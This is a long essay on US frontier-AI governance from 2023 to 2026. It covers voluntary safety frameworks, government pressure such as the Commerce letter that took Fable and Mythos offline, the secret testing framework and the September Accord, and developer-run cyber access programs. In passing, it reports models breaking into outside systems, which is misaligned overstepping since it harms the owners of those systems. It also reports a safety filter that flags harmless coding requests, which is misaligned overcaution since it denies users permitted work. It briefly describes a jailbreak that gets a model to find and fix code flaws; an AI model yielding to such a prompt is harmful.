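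OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine how models work. Each organization has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

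These agreements provide a public way to check whether a promise is kept, which most of the 634 soft-law programs lacked. They could also make the legal backstops more effective. If METR reported that Anthropic had released a model without the safeguards in its policy, the FTC would have evidence it could not easily have gathered itself, and the hospital's lawyers could use the same report.

The comparison with bank examiners is too generous, though. An examiner works for a government agency that can restrict a bank's business, and the bank cannot refuse the inspection. METR can publish what it finds, but its access depends on an agreement with the company it evaluates. OpenAI also releases models so often that a report three months late might describe one that most customers had stopped using. An evaluator can reveal that a company has broken its policy, but it can't stop the company from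 changing the policy first.

### When a promise starts to cost money

Supporters of soft law see easy revision as one of its main strengths. Thierer cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that policy is never finished and that people should improve it in small steps as they discover their mistakes. Developers wrote the first safety frameworks with little evidence about which tests were informative or which safeguards worked. If they could never relax a mistaken threshold, they would needlessly withhold useful models, and they would probably promise much less in the first place. Thierer wants technology laws to expire within two years unless lawmakers renew them, so it would be inconsistent for him to expect companies to keep their initial commitments unchanged for longer.

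The objection to self-regulation is that a company has the strongest reason to revise a promise just when the promise begins to restrict it. Suppose a delay for safety work would cost a developer $300 million a month. If the developer rewrites its framework to avoid the delay, it expects to lose $300 million in business from customers who no longer trust it, and it faces a 10% chance of a $500 million legal penalty. The total expected cost is $350 million, the same as a delay of about five weeks. If the safety work takes a month, the developer will keep its promise. If the work takes three months, the delay would cost $900 million, so the developer saves $550 million by revising the framework.

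A promise that a company can revise still constrains the company, but only to a limited extent. It works best when keeping it requires little sacrifice. Resident evaluators can strengthen the promise by making sure that customers, employees and reporters notice a convenient revision, which gives the company more to lose by making one.

A developer could also make its promises firmer without making them permanent. It could tighten a rule immediately but give six months' notice before loosening one, or apply a looser rule only to models it had not yet begun to train. This would leave time to correct mistakes and prevent the developer from dropping a safeguard in the week it was due to apply. The developer could still abandon the notice period, but doing so would be much harder to present as a routine update.

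Thierer says soft law should be compared with the realistic alternative, which is often no governance at all. Safety frameworks do well by that standard. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards before release under its own policy, although Congress has passed no law that would have required it to.

Winter and Bullock reply that soft law and self-regulation are not enough for a technology with major military uses. They think some regulation is almost inevitable, and that governments need years to hire experts and set up secure testing. If officials rely on companies' promises and fail to prepare, they may respond to a crisis with hasty, excessive rules, the outcome Thierer most wants to avoid.

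## When a voluntary commitment is not voluntary: government pressure from 2023 to 2026

In the summer of 2026 the US government acted in a hurry on frontier AI without passing any law. Officials made requests, negotiated in private and sent one company a letter that took two of its models off the market, while the White House described its testing program as voluntary. A company's promise under those conditions may be self-regulation in name only, depending on what would have happened if the company had refused.

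### Persuasion, threats and the Supreme Court

Jawboning is informal government pressure on private parties to do something no law requires. Presidents have often used it to hold down prices. In April 1962, U.S. Steel announced a price increase of $6 a ton. President Kennedy denounced it at a press conference, the Justice Department began an antitrust inquiry, and the Pentagon steered orders to steelmakers that had not raised their prices. U.S. Steel withdrew the increase within three days, although no law limited what it could charge.

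Officials may persuade people, but under the First Amendment they may not use threats to suppress speech. The leading case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited to ask what they had done. The commission had no power to ban a book or prosecute anyone, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. The Supreme Court ruled that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats".

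The Court unanimously applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook some of its violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices ruled that this would be illegal coercion if true. Lower courts had looked at the official's wording and tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. The Supreme Court found these factors useful but did not require all of them to point to coercion. Such a victory may achieve little, since an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from a claim for damages.

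Another case from 2024, *Murthy v. Missouri*, shows how hard jawboning is to prove. Two states and five social media users sued over federal officials' efforts to get platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court dismissed the case without deciding whether the officials had gone too far. The platforms had their own reasons for moderating such posts and had started doing so before much of the pressure, so the users could not show that the government had caused the removals they complained about.

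All three cases were about speech. A request to delay a model for fear of cyberattacks is not obviously an attempt to suppress speech, so a developer might not be able to rely on the cases. They are still a good guide to telling a request from an order.

### Bambauer against jawboning, Wu for it

The legal scholar Derek Bambauer made the general case against informal pressure in a 2015 article, *Against Jawboning*. He wrote about internet companies, which are easy to pressure because they carry other people's material and lose little by dropping any one piece. His main objection was that officials use threats to get results that the Constitution or a statute bars them from ordering openly. Informal pressure also leaves no public record for voters or judges to examine. He thought it least legitimate where the law most firmly limits what the government may do.

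Tim Wu, a law professor who later advised President Biden on competition, had defended the practice in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, a formal rule may come too early and then be hard to remove. A warning letter or a speech takes less effort, and the agency can drop it when it learns more. Wu thought the argument was much weaker for mature industries.

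Wu's argument closely resembles Thierer's case for soft law, except that Wu thought an agency's threats could themselves be a useful way to regulate, while Thierer wants officials mostly to bring people together.

Five questions drawn from this debate help to show how voluntary a commitment is:

1. Has the government threatened to do something bad to a company that refuses?
2. Does it have the legal power to carry out the threat?
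3. Could the company realistically refuse?
4. Has the government published the criteria that the company has to meet?
5. Can a court review what the government did?

The first three questions are about coercion, and the last two are about whether anyone can hold officials to account for it. Informal pressure can be just as coercive as an ordinary licensing law, but without the published criteria or the way to challenge decisions in court that such a law provides.

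### The commitments of July 2023

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On July 21 those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, agreed to eight commitments. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the commitments explicitly targeted frontier models. Eight more companies joined in September.

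In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They also promised to help people recognize AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then on the market.

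The White House presented the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. The White House also announced in a fact sheet that an executive order would follow, and Biden signed one on October 30, 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

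Calling this a threat would be a stretch. Governments often tell an industry that they plan to regulate it, and a company that declined to sign would have faced the same future rules as one that agreed. The White House had little power in July 2023 to stop a company from releasing a model, and there is no sign that it punished anyone for staying out. A company could have refused to sign, though it would have been embarrassing to do so while its rivals stood next to the president.

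The criteria in the 2023 commitments were public, although their vagueness partly explains why companies scored unevenly on keeping their promises. The government had ordered nothing, so a court had nothing to review. The commitments were therefore close to voluntary, which is what the White House called them.

### A voluntary review that almost didn't happen

By spring 2026 Anthropic had shown with Mythos that a model could be very good at finding software flaws, and Trump's advisers disagreed about how to respond. The Commerce Department already had agreements with frontier developers to test models before release, and a draft executive order would have built on them. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House invited the heads of five companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, then canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives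 were already in the air. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning.

Sacks reportedly passed on a fear within the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, slow American companies down and help China. The draft had no legal force and included a clause ruling out mandatory licensing, but it would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein mention a recent three-month period in which developers released six models, so it was fair to ask whether the testers could keep up.

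They thought the draft's benefits outweighed its drawbacks and that dropping it would not keep officials out of AI. The government would instead get access to models through private channels, on terms that varied from case to case. They also warned that a White House under pressure after a serious cyber incident would overreach. Events the next month lent this warning considerable support, though the incident that triggered them was minor.

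On June 2, Trump signed a revised order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of cyber abilities to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Officials had 60 days to design a framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered. Developers could also use the framework to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Public release would presumably come after that, so the total wait could exceed 30 days.

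The signed order kept the clause stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But elsewhere it left every agency's existing legal powers intact, which turned out to matter more. Like most executive orders, it gave private parties no rights they could enforce in court.

As written, the June order contained no threat and let companies refuse. But its criteria were secret, and a developer who thought the NSA had misjudged a model could not have appealed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that a voluntary program would also leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to get the most advanced models for their own staff, which made the government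 a more important customer of the companies it was asking to cooperate.

Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, immediately argued that the order would create an involuntary licensing system. On June 26, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that events had proved him right. The order's text did not support his claim, but what the government did ten days after Trump signed it gave the claim much more support.

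### The letter of June 12

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a government license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, describes threats of criminal and civil penalties. According to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*, Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

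Lutnick gave no reason for the restriction. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It reviewed a demonstration and found that the flaws were minor, already known, and detectable by other public models without a jailbreak. Anthropic is an interested party, but the Commerce Department did not publish a different account.

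The letter was more than jawboning because Lutnick issued an order under a statute, though whether the statute allowed it is a separate question. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department has regularly used to tell chip companies privately that they need a license to sell to particular Chinese customers. The department had never used such a letter to cut off almost everyone outside the country and many people inside it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also calls the move unprecedented, because it applied a law about transfers of technology to the use of a model.

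An essay in the Harvard Law Review found that the legal citations in Lutnick's letter were a poor fit for what it ordered. One regulation he cited covers military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his order also applied to British and Canadian users. He did not explain what military intelligence use the models made possible. Anthropic might also have been able to claim an exemption for software already widely available.

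Anthropic would have had some difficulty getting a judge to hear those arguments. The 2018 law exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge a federal agency. Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, but a lawsuit takes months, and its customers had lost access within hours. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

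The government relaxed the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick had dropped the license requirement for access to Mythos 5 by Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organizations. The requirement still applied to everyone else and to Fable. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and access returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

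The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The commitments were formally the company's choice, but it is hard to call them voluntary when the government was keeping Anthropic's best models off the market at the time. If Anthropic had adopted the same measures a month earlier, they would have been an ordinary self-imposed policy.

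Some observers thought the company had brought this on itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher who said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Others suspected the government was retaliating for the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon. Ball said he could not tell whether this was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme hawkishness about national security. Lutnick could have addressed these suspicions by explaining his decision, but he had not done so.

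Girnus's remark suggests that a developer that reports a dangerous capability under its safety framework gives officials a reason to step in, while a less candid rival may escape attention. If reporting a danger leads to an unexplained shutdown, companies will have less reason to look for dangers or publish what they find.

### OpenAI waits for a green light

On June 26, two weeks after Lutnick's letter, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had planned to make the model generally available that day, but instead gave it to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it did this at the government's request. Altman called it "bad news". On July 8, news came that the administration had approved a broad launch.

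Nobody is known to have threatened OpenAI, even with the kind of reminder about the attorney general that the distributors in *Bantam Books* received. Perhaps nobody needed to, because OpenAI had just watched the government shut down its closest competitor's models, and the export control law applied to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic.

A rough calculation shows why a developer would agree. The request delayed GPT-5.6 by 12 days, and Anthropic's models were unavailable for about 19. Let *p* be the chance that a developer who ignores such a request suffers a similar shutdown, and suppose first that a day of shutdown costs as much as a day of delay. Waiting is then cheaper if:

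*p* × 19 > 12

Waiting is therefore cheaper whenever *p* is above 63%. But cutting off customers who have built a product around a model is worse than making them wait for it. If a day of shutdown costs three times as much as a day of delay, waiting is cheaper whenever *p* is above 12 ÷ 57, or 21%. A limited preview also brings in some money during the delay, which lowers the threshold further. OpenAI was therefore free to refuse only in the sense that U.S. Steel had been free to keep its prices up.

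The request had no published criteria. Ball wrote that literally "nobody" knew what a company had to do to get approval, and that even the administration did not seem to know. Axios reported that OpenAI said the reviews were not sustainable.

There was also no order for a court to review. OpenAI could have sued over the pressure, but it would have been suing the officials whose approval it was waiting for. A customer who wanted the model sooner would have struggled to prove that the government had caused the delay, because OpenAI often releases models in stages for its own reasons. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* had the same problem proving causation.

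Wu's argument supports the government a little here. If the government really was worried about GPT-5.6, a 12-day request did far less damage than a hasty regulation lasting years would have. But other companies can learn how to behave from a warning only if they can tell what it was about. Officials never explained what had worried or satisfied them, so Google could not have used the episode to prepare its next model.

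### The framework that nobody could read

The framework Trump ordered in June was ready by early August. On August 4 officials discussed it at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, and the companies agreed to it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration did not plan to publish it.

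Her sources and other news reports outlined the framework. It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A developer can hand over a nearly finished model for up to 30 days before release. Officials from several agencies then test it under tight security, and the developer's employees may have limited access to it in the meantime.

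That last condition goes further than most safety frameworks because it restricts how a company uses its model internally. It would also give staff less chance to find faults in the month before a launch.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. Nolan points out that this excludes the Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary test can also put pressure on companies that are not invited to take it. Some American developers of open models were unhappy to be exempt because customers might prefer a product that the government had apparently approved.

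Thierer condemned the framework, telling Nolan that the administration "appears destined to give us something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden had. He called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". His criticism is consistent with his earlier views, because he recommends soft law developed in open meetings, and a few large companies had agreed with officials on a text that nobody else could see.

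The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reached nearly the same conclusion and called the framework voluntary "in name only". As an example of how a president could abuse the secrecy, it said the administration could secretly name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, giving it early access to the best models, and leave out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that this happened, but the public would have no way to find out if it had.

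Secrecy also defeats one purpose of testing, which is to reassure people. Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, asked in *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) how anyone could know a model was under control when the tests and their results were secret. He also wondered whether a company that had made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved its model. If not, a secret approval might protect the company more than the public.

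There is a reasonable case for keeping part of such a framework secret. Publishing a detailed list of the attacks in the NSA's test would help foreign spies and let developers train their models to do well on the test. But officials could have published the definitions, the deadlines, the names of the trusted partners and a way to appeal without revealing any test questions.

### The Accord of September 29

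A series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems increased the pressure for rules over the summer, but Trump still opposed new legislation. On September 29 he met the leaders of the largest AI companies at the White House, and Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, and that day he ordered federal agencies to do the same.

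As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the Accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including dangers from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and that keep it from breaking into systems unintentionally;
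- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that some accounts describe is almost certainly the same document as the Accord. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the Joint Commitment name for a four-point plan that the same six companies signed after the same meeting, with the same provisions on controls, audits and board oversight. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, mention only one document from that day and call it the Accord.

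The Accord created no legal duties, and nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". Its text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, as the 2023 commitments did, but in 2023 the White House was planning them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, who had signed the Accord, called it only "a start", while Sacks, who had returned as an adviser, treated it as the solution.

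A company could probably have refused to sign. The Accord doesn't require anyone's approval to release a model, and the government had not threatened anybody over it. But after June, every developer knew that the Commerce Department could take its models off the market on a Friday evening, so they all had good reason to stay on friendly terms with the president. Most of the signatories were also doing much of what they agreed to before they signed, so they had little to change. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their agreement came from pressure.

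The published text improves on the August framework, but it doesn't specify how good a control has to be or how independent an auditor has to be. Mascellino reports that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which leaves most of those details to them.

It is also unclear who would act if a company broke a voluntary commitment. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act when a company breaks a public promise.

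### Too much coercion or too little

The six measures differ much more in how coercive they were than in how accountable:

| Measure | Threat | Legal power | Real option to refuse | Published criteria | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments, July 2023 | Only of future rules | Very little | Yes | Yes, but vague | No order to review |
| Executive order, June 2 | None | None in the order itself | Yes, on paper | No | No enforceable rights |
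| Letter to Anthropic, June 12 | Criminal and civil penalties | Claimed, but doubtful | No | No | Possible, but narrow and slow |
| Request on GPT-5.6, June 26 | Implied | The power used on June 12 | Hardly | No | Very difficult |
| Testing framework, August | Implied | The power used on June 12 | Doubtful | No | Very difficult |
| Accord, September 29 | Vague mention of future rules | None in the text | Probably | Yes, but incomplete | No order to review |

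In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (July 2026), Londoño called the process a "licensing system in disguise" and argued that it was worse in some ways than an open licensing system. He dislikes the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, but wrote that the agency at least has to decide on technical grounds, follow a known procedure and answer to Congress. The White House, by contrast, had negotiated privately with Anthropic over a danger it had never publicly described.

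By October Londoño was much more positive. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called the new document "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, while noting that other questions remained open. He was applying the same principles to a different government policy. In July the government was deciding when companies could release their models, and in September it asked them to set up controls and check that the controls worked.

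Anthropic said it had worked with the US government and others for weeks before the launch, testing Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. If that is right, cooperating didn't protect the company, which qualifies his July claim that the shutdown showed companies would probably face retaliation if they skipped the supposedly voluntary tests. The harsher lesson for OpenAI was that it should not launch until somebody in the government had clearly said yes.

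Other critics think the government did too little. Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in the Brookings article *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the Accord lets companies decide how wide and deep their own oversight should be. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the June order, arguing that a voluntary program cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", whether that developer is reckless, is controlled by a foreign adversary, or changes its mind.

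The article gave Trump credit for choosing cybersecurity, a danger that testers can measure fairly objectively because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. The order already provided for a test and a threshold, so the writer thought only a political decision stood in the way of making the review compulsory. This underrates the difficulty. The Fable dispute was about whether one working jailbreak mattered when other models could find the same flaws, and a pass-or-fail test of a model's abilities would not have settled that.

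The charges that the government coerced companies and that it bound nobody can both be true. Pressure works on companies with something to lose, such as Anthropic, which had customers to keep and a stock market listing to prepare. It has little effect on a foreign laboratory that lets anyone download its model for free. The summer's arrangements therefore put the most pressure on developers that already tested their models carefully, and hardly affected the ones that a safety rule would most need to reach.

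The summer was a defeat for permissionless innovation, though no legislature had voted for it. Thierer asks whether innovators need officials' permission, and in late June OpenAI did, although the president had signed an order three weeks earlier that disclaimed any such requirement. The 2023 commitments and the Accord were much more compatible with permissionless innovation, because neither made a company wait for permission.

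Several of the critics eventually asked for legislation. Londoño wants Congress to create a clear and limited process for significant risks, with checks on the officials who run it. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only with public disclosure and access to the courts. Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law".

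They would write very different laws, and most of what they want would still fail Thierer's permission test. But under a statute, a developer would at least know what it had to prove and be able to appeal to a judge. Anthropic had neither advantage on June 12.

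## When the developer is the one who gives permission

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. A tester who wants to use OpenAI's strongest cybersecurity model must first get OpenAI's approval. No government official requires this, so the arrangement passes Thierer's permission test. But "permissionless" has had two meanings from the start, and this arrangement fits only the one about the state, because the tester still needs the company's permission.

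### Asking the owner and asking the state

CircleID (2014) credits Vint Cerf with coining the term "permissionless innovation". Cerf liked to illustrate it with Google, his employer. Business Insider's *The Googler known as the 'father of the internet' defends an institution* reports that he said at a 2017 conference that Google's founders didn't need permission to start their service, and "they just put it up". Cerf was defending the open internet soon after Ajit Pai, an opponent of strict rules for broadband companies, became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In this context, "permission" meant permission from the companies whose networks carried Google's traffic.

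On the telephone network, by contrast, AT&T decided for decades what Americans could attach to their phones. It even banned the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that nobody else in the room could listen. The FCC sided with AT&T in 1955, but a court overruled it the next year. In 1968 the commission let customers connect any device that did not harm the network, and other companies could eventually sell modems and answering machines without AT&T's consent. This government rule took away a private owner's power to refuse. An Internet Society blog post also contrasts the internet with closed telephone networks, and attributes the internet's inventiveness mainly to its open architecture.

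Cerf wanted people to be able to build on the network without asking its owners or the state. In a 2012 op-ed, excerpted in NNSquad's *Vint Cerf (New York Times op-ed): "Keep the Internet Open"*, he warned that 40 governments were censoring the internet, up from about four a decade earlier.

Thierer also credits Cerf, but describes the benefit as being able to offer new services "without seeking the approval of regulators beforehand". He counts nationwide broadband companies among the innovators, whereas Cerf saw them as possible gatekeepers.

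### The dispute over net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should carry all lawful traffic without blocking it, slowing it down or charging websites for priority. The FCC adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

Thierer opposed such rules long before he wrote about permissionless innovation. In 2003 he and Wayne Crews published a Cato Institute book that called forced access to private networks "infrastructure socialism". In a Cato paper the next year, he argued that regulators should wait for clear harm before acting. He thought network owners had good reason to carry popular services, because those were what customers paid for. He also thought companies would invest less in new networks if they could not decide how to run them.

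Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, made the opposing case in *Internet Architecture and Innovation* (2010). On a neutral network, someone with an odd idea and little money can try it. If the network's owner can block the idea or charge for carrying it, the inventor has to persuade a company that may not understand it or may sell a competing product. Investors may stay away as a result. Van Schewick did not think competition between providers would solve the problem, because changing providers is a nuisance, and customers whose video keeps freezing may blame the video service.

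T-Mobile's Binge On shows how far the two positions differ. From November 2015, the company let customers watch video from participating services without using their data allowance. Services could join for free if they met T-Mobile's technical requirements. Under Thierer's default, T-Mobile should have been free to try this and see whether customers liked it. Van Schewick published a report criticizing the plan, partly because small services could struggle to meet the requirements and would then lose viewers to those that had joined. Thierer's approach leaves small services dependent on T-Mobile's judgment, which van Schewick's would subject to review by the FCC.

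Many supporters of the rules predicted widespread blocking after the 2017 repeal, and it did not happen, which supports Thierer's view. But California and other states passed their own rules, and providers knew that a later FCC might restore the federal ones, so the repeal was a poor test of what owners would do if nobody could stop them.

A company can also choose to let outsiders build on its technology without negotiating with each of them first. Henry Chesbrough and Marshall Van Alstyne treated this form of permissionless innovation as a business practice in a 2015 column in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. On their view, the company gives up some control but may gain products that its own staff would not have thought of.

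For most purposes, almost anyone with a credit card can build software on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic under standard terms. Safety frameworks create exceptions. In Coase's account, an employer directs employees who have agreed to follow instructions, but a developer that applies a capability threshold also decides what its customers may do.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Both cost the same, but Mythos customers also have to provide information about themselves.

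From June, Fable 5 routed certain questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said the safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic later added a stricter filter, which it admitted would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding.

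For most customers, the difference between Mythos and Fable is small. On a test of scientific research tasks listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to the safeguards. But someone whose job is to write working attacks on software would find Fable far less useful.

For security work there are three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

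- Defense Access covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
- Red Team Access covers penetration testing and writing attacks. It is for organizations only, with up to 75 approved users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and the links between banks. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic sets no target for a decision.

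OpenAI's program is called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue makes some models less likely to refuse defensive work, but as of late November, Astra was not one of them. Daybreak Red does this for Astra and also gives access to a specialized model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Access to the newer GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that only a small number of customers would get it at first, because of fears that it could be misused.

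| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Individuals for the lowest level, organizations for all three | Adults for Blue, organizations for Blue and Red |
| Who decides | Anthropic, working with the US government on the highest level | OpenAI |
| What counts | Identity, account security and, for higher levels, proof of professional testing | Identity, risk, intended use and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely |
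| After a refusal | The applicant can apply again after seven days | Some applicants can try again, but support staff cannot override the decision |

Anthropic's criteria for testing firms are specific. A small firm without a recognized accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers, and can show a recent client reference or similar evidence. A tester who works alone, however skilled, can't get past the first level. OpenAI's criteria give it more discretion, since people can disagree about who strengthens cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI also tells customers that buying its products does not guarantee approval.

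Neither company describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI says its support staff can't give details of the checks behind a failed verification. It also acknowledges that it removed some people's access to Daybreak Blue after its own technical error. It apologized and invited them to apply again, but did not promise to restore their access.

Security researcher Helton's essay *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's programs to the "know your customer" checks that banks use against money laundering. The comparison is a good one, but American lenders must also tell people the main reasons they were refused credit, and the AI programs have no similar requirement. There is a case for some secrecy, since a criminal who knew exactly how OpenAI checked identities could fool the company more easily. But OpenAI could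 give a general reason, or let an independent reviewer see the details, without publishing its methods.

The strictest limits apply to people who want to build something for others. A firm with Mythos access needs separate approval for each security service or product it offers, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let users ask the model their own questions. OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from sharing their access. This is the opposite of permissionless in Cerf's sense, and much closer to AT&T's control over what people could attach to a telephone. The restriction is easier to defend than AT&T's, because a product that let strangers question Mythos freely would defeat the purpose of vetting its users.

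Thierer's question about permission arises again with Specialized Access, the highest level of access. Anthropic reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't say whether officials can veto one. If they can, a company that wants to use Mythos to test a power grid needs a public official's permission, even though the reply comes from Anthropic.

### When customers cannot see the refusal

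Customers can object to a restriction only if they know about it. In 2007 Comcast, a large internet provider, was secretly interfering with BitTorrent, a file-sharing program, and many users did not know why their transfers failed. Reporters confirmed the interference with their own tests, and the FCC ordered Comcast to stop in 2008, though a court later overturned the order.

Anthropic did something similar when it launched Fable 5 in June. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the model silently downgraded some requests about advanced AI development, and that Anthropic disclosed this only in a 319-page safety document. A researcher could have spent days on poor answers without knowing they came from a weaker model.

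The day after the launch, Anthropic apologized and said customers would now see each time Fable passed a request to the weaker model. The reversal came much faster than the FCC's response to Comcast, and it supports Thierer's view that public criticism can correct a company without a regulator. But the critics included well-known researchers, and a single tester with a rejected application would get far less attention.

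Anthropic kept the restriction itself. One reason it gave was national security, since it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Another was that its terms forbid customers to use Claude to create competing AI systems. Van Schewick's warning about owners who disadvantage their rivals applies directly to the second reason. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, suggested the reverse, that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work and everyone else should have access. His proposal would restrain the company most able to race ahead, but it would give competitors who might be less careful access to the model.

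### Can a rejected customer leave?

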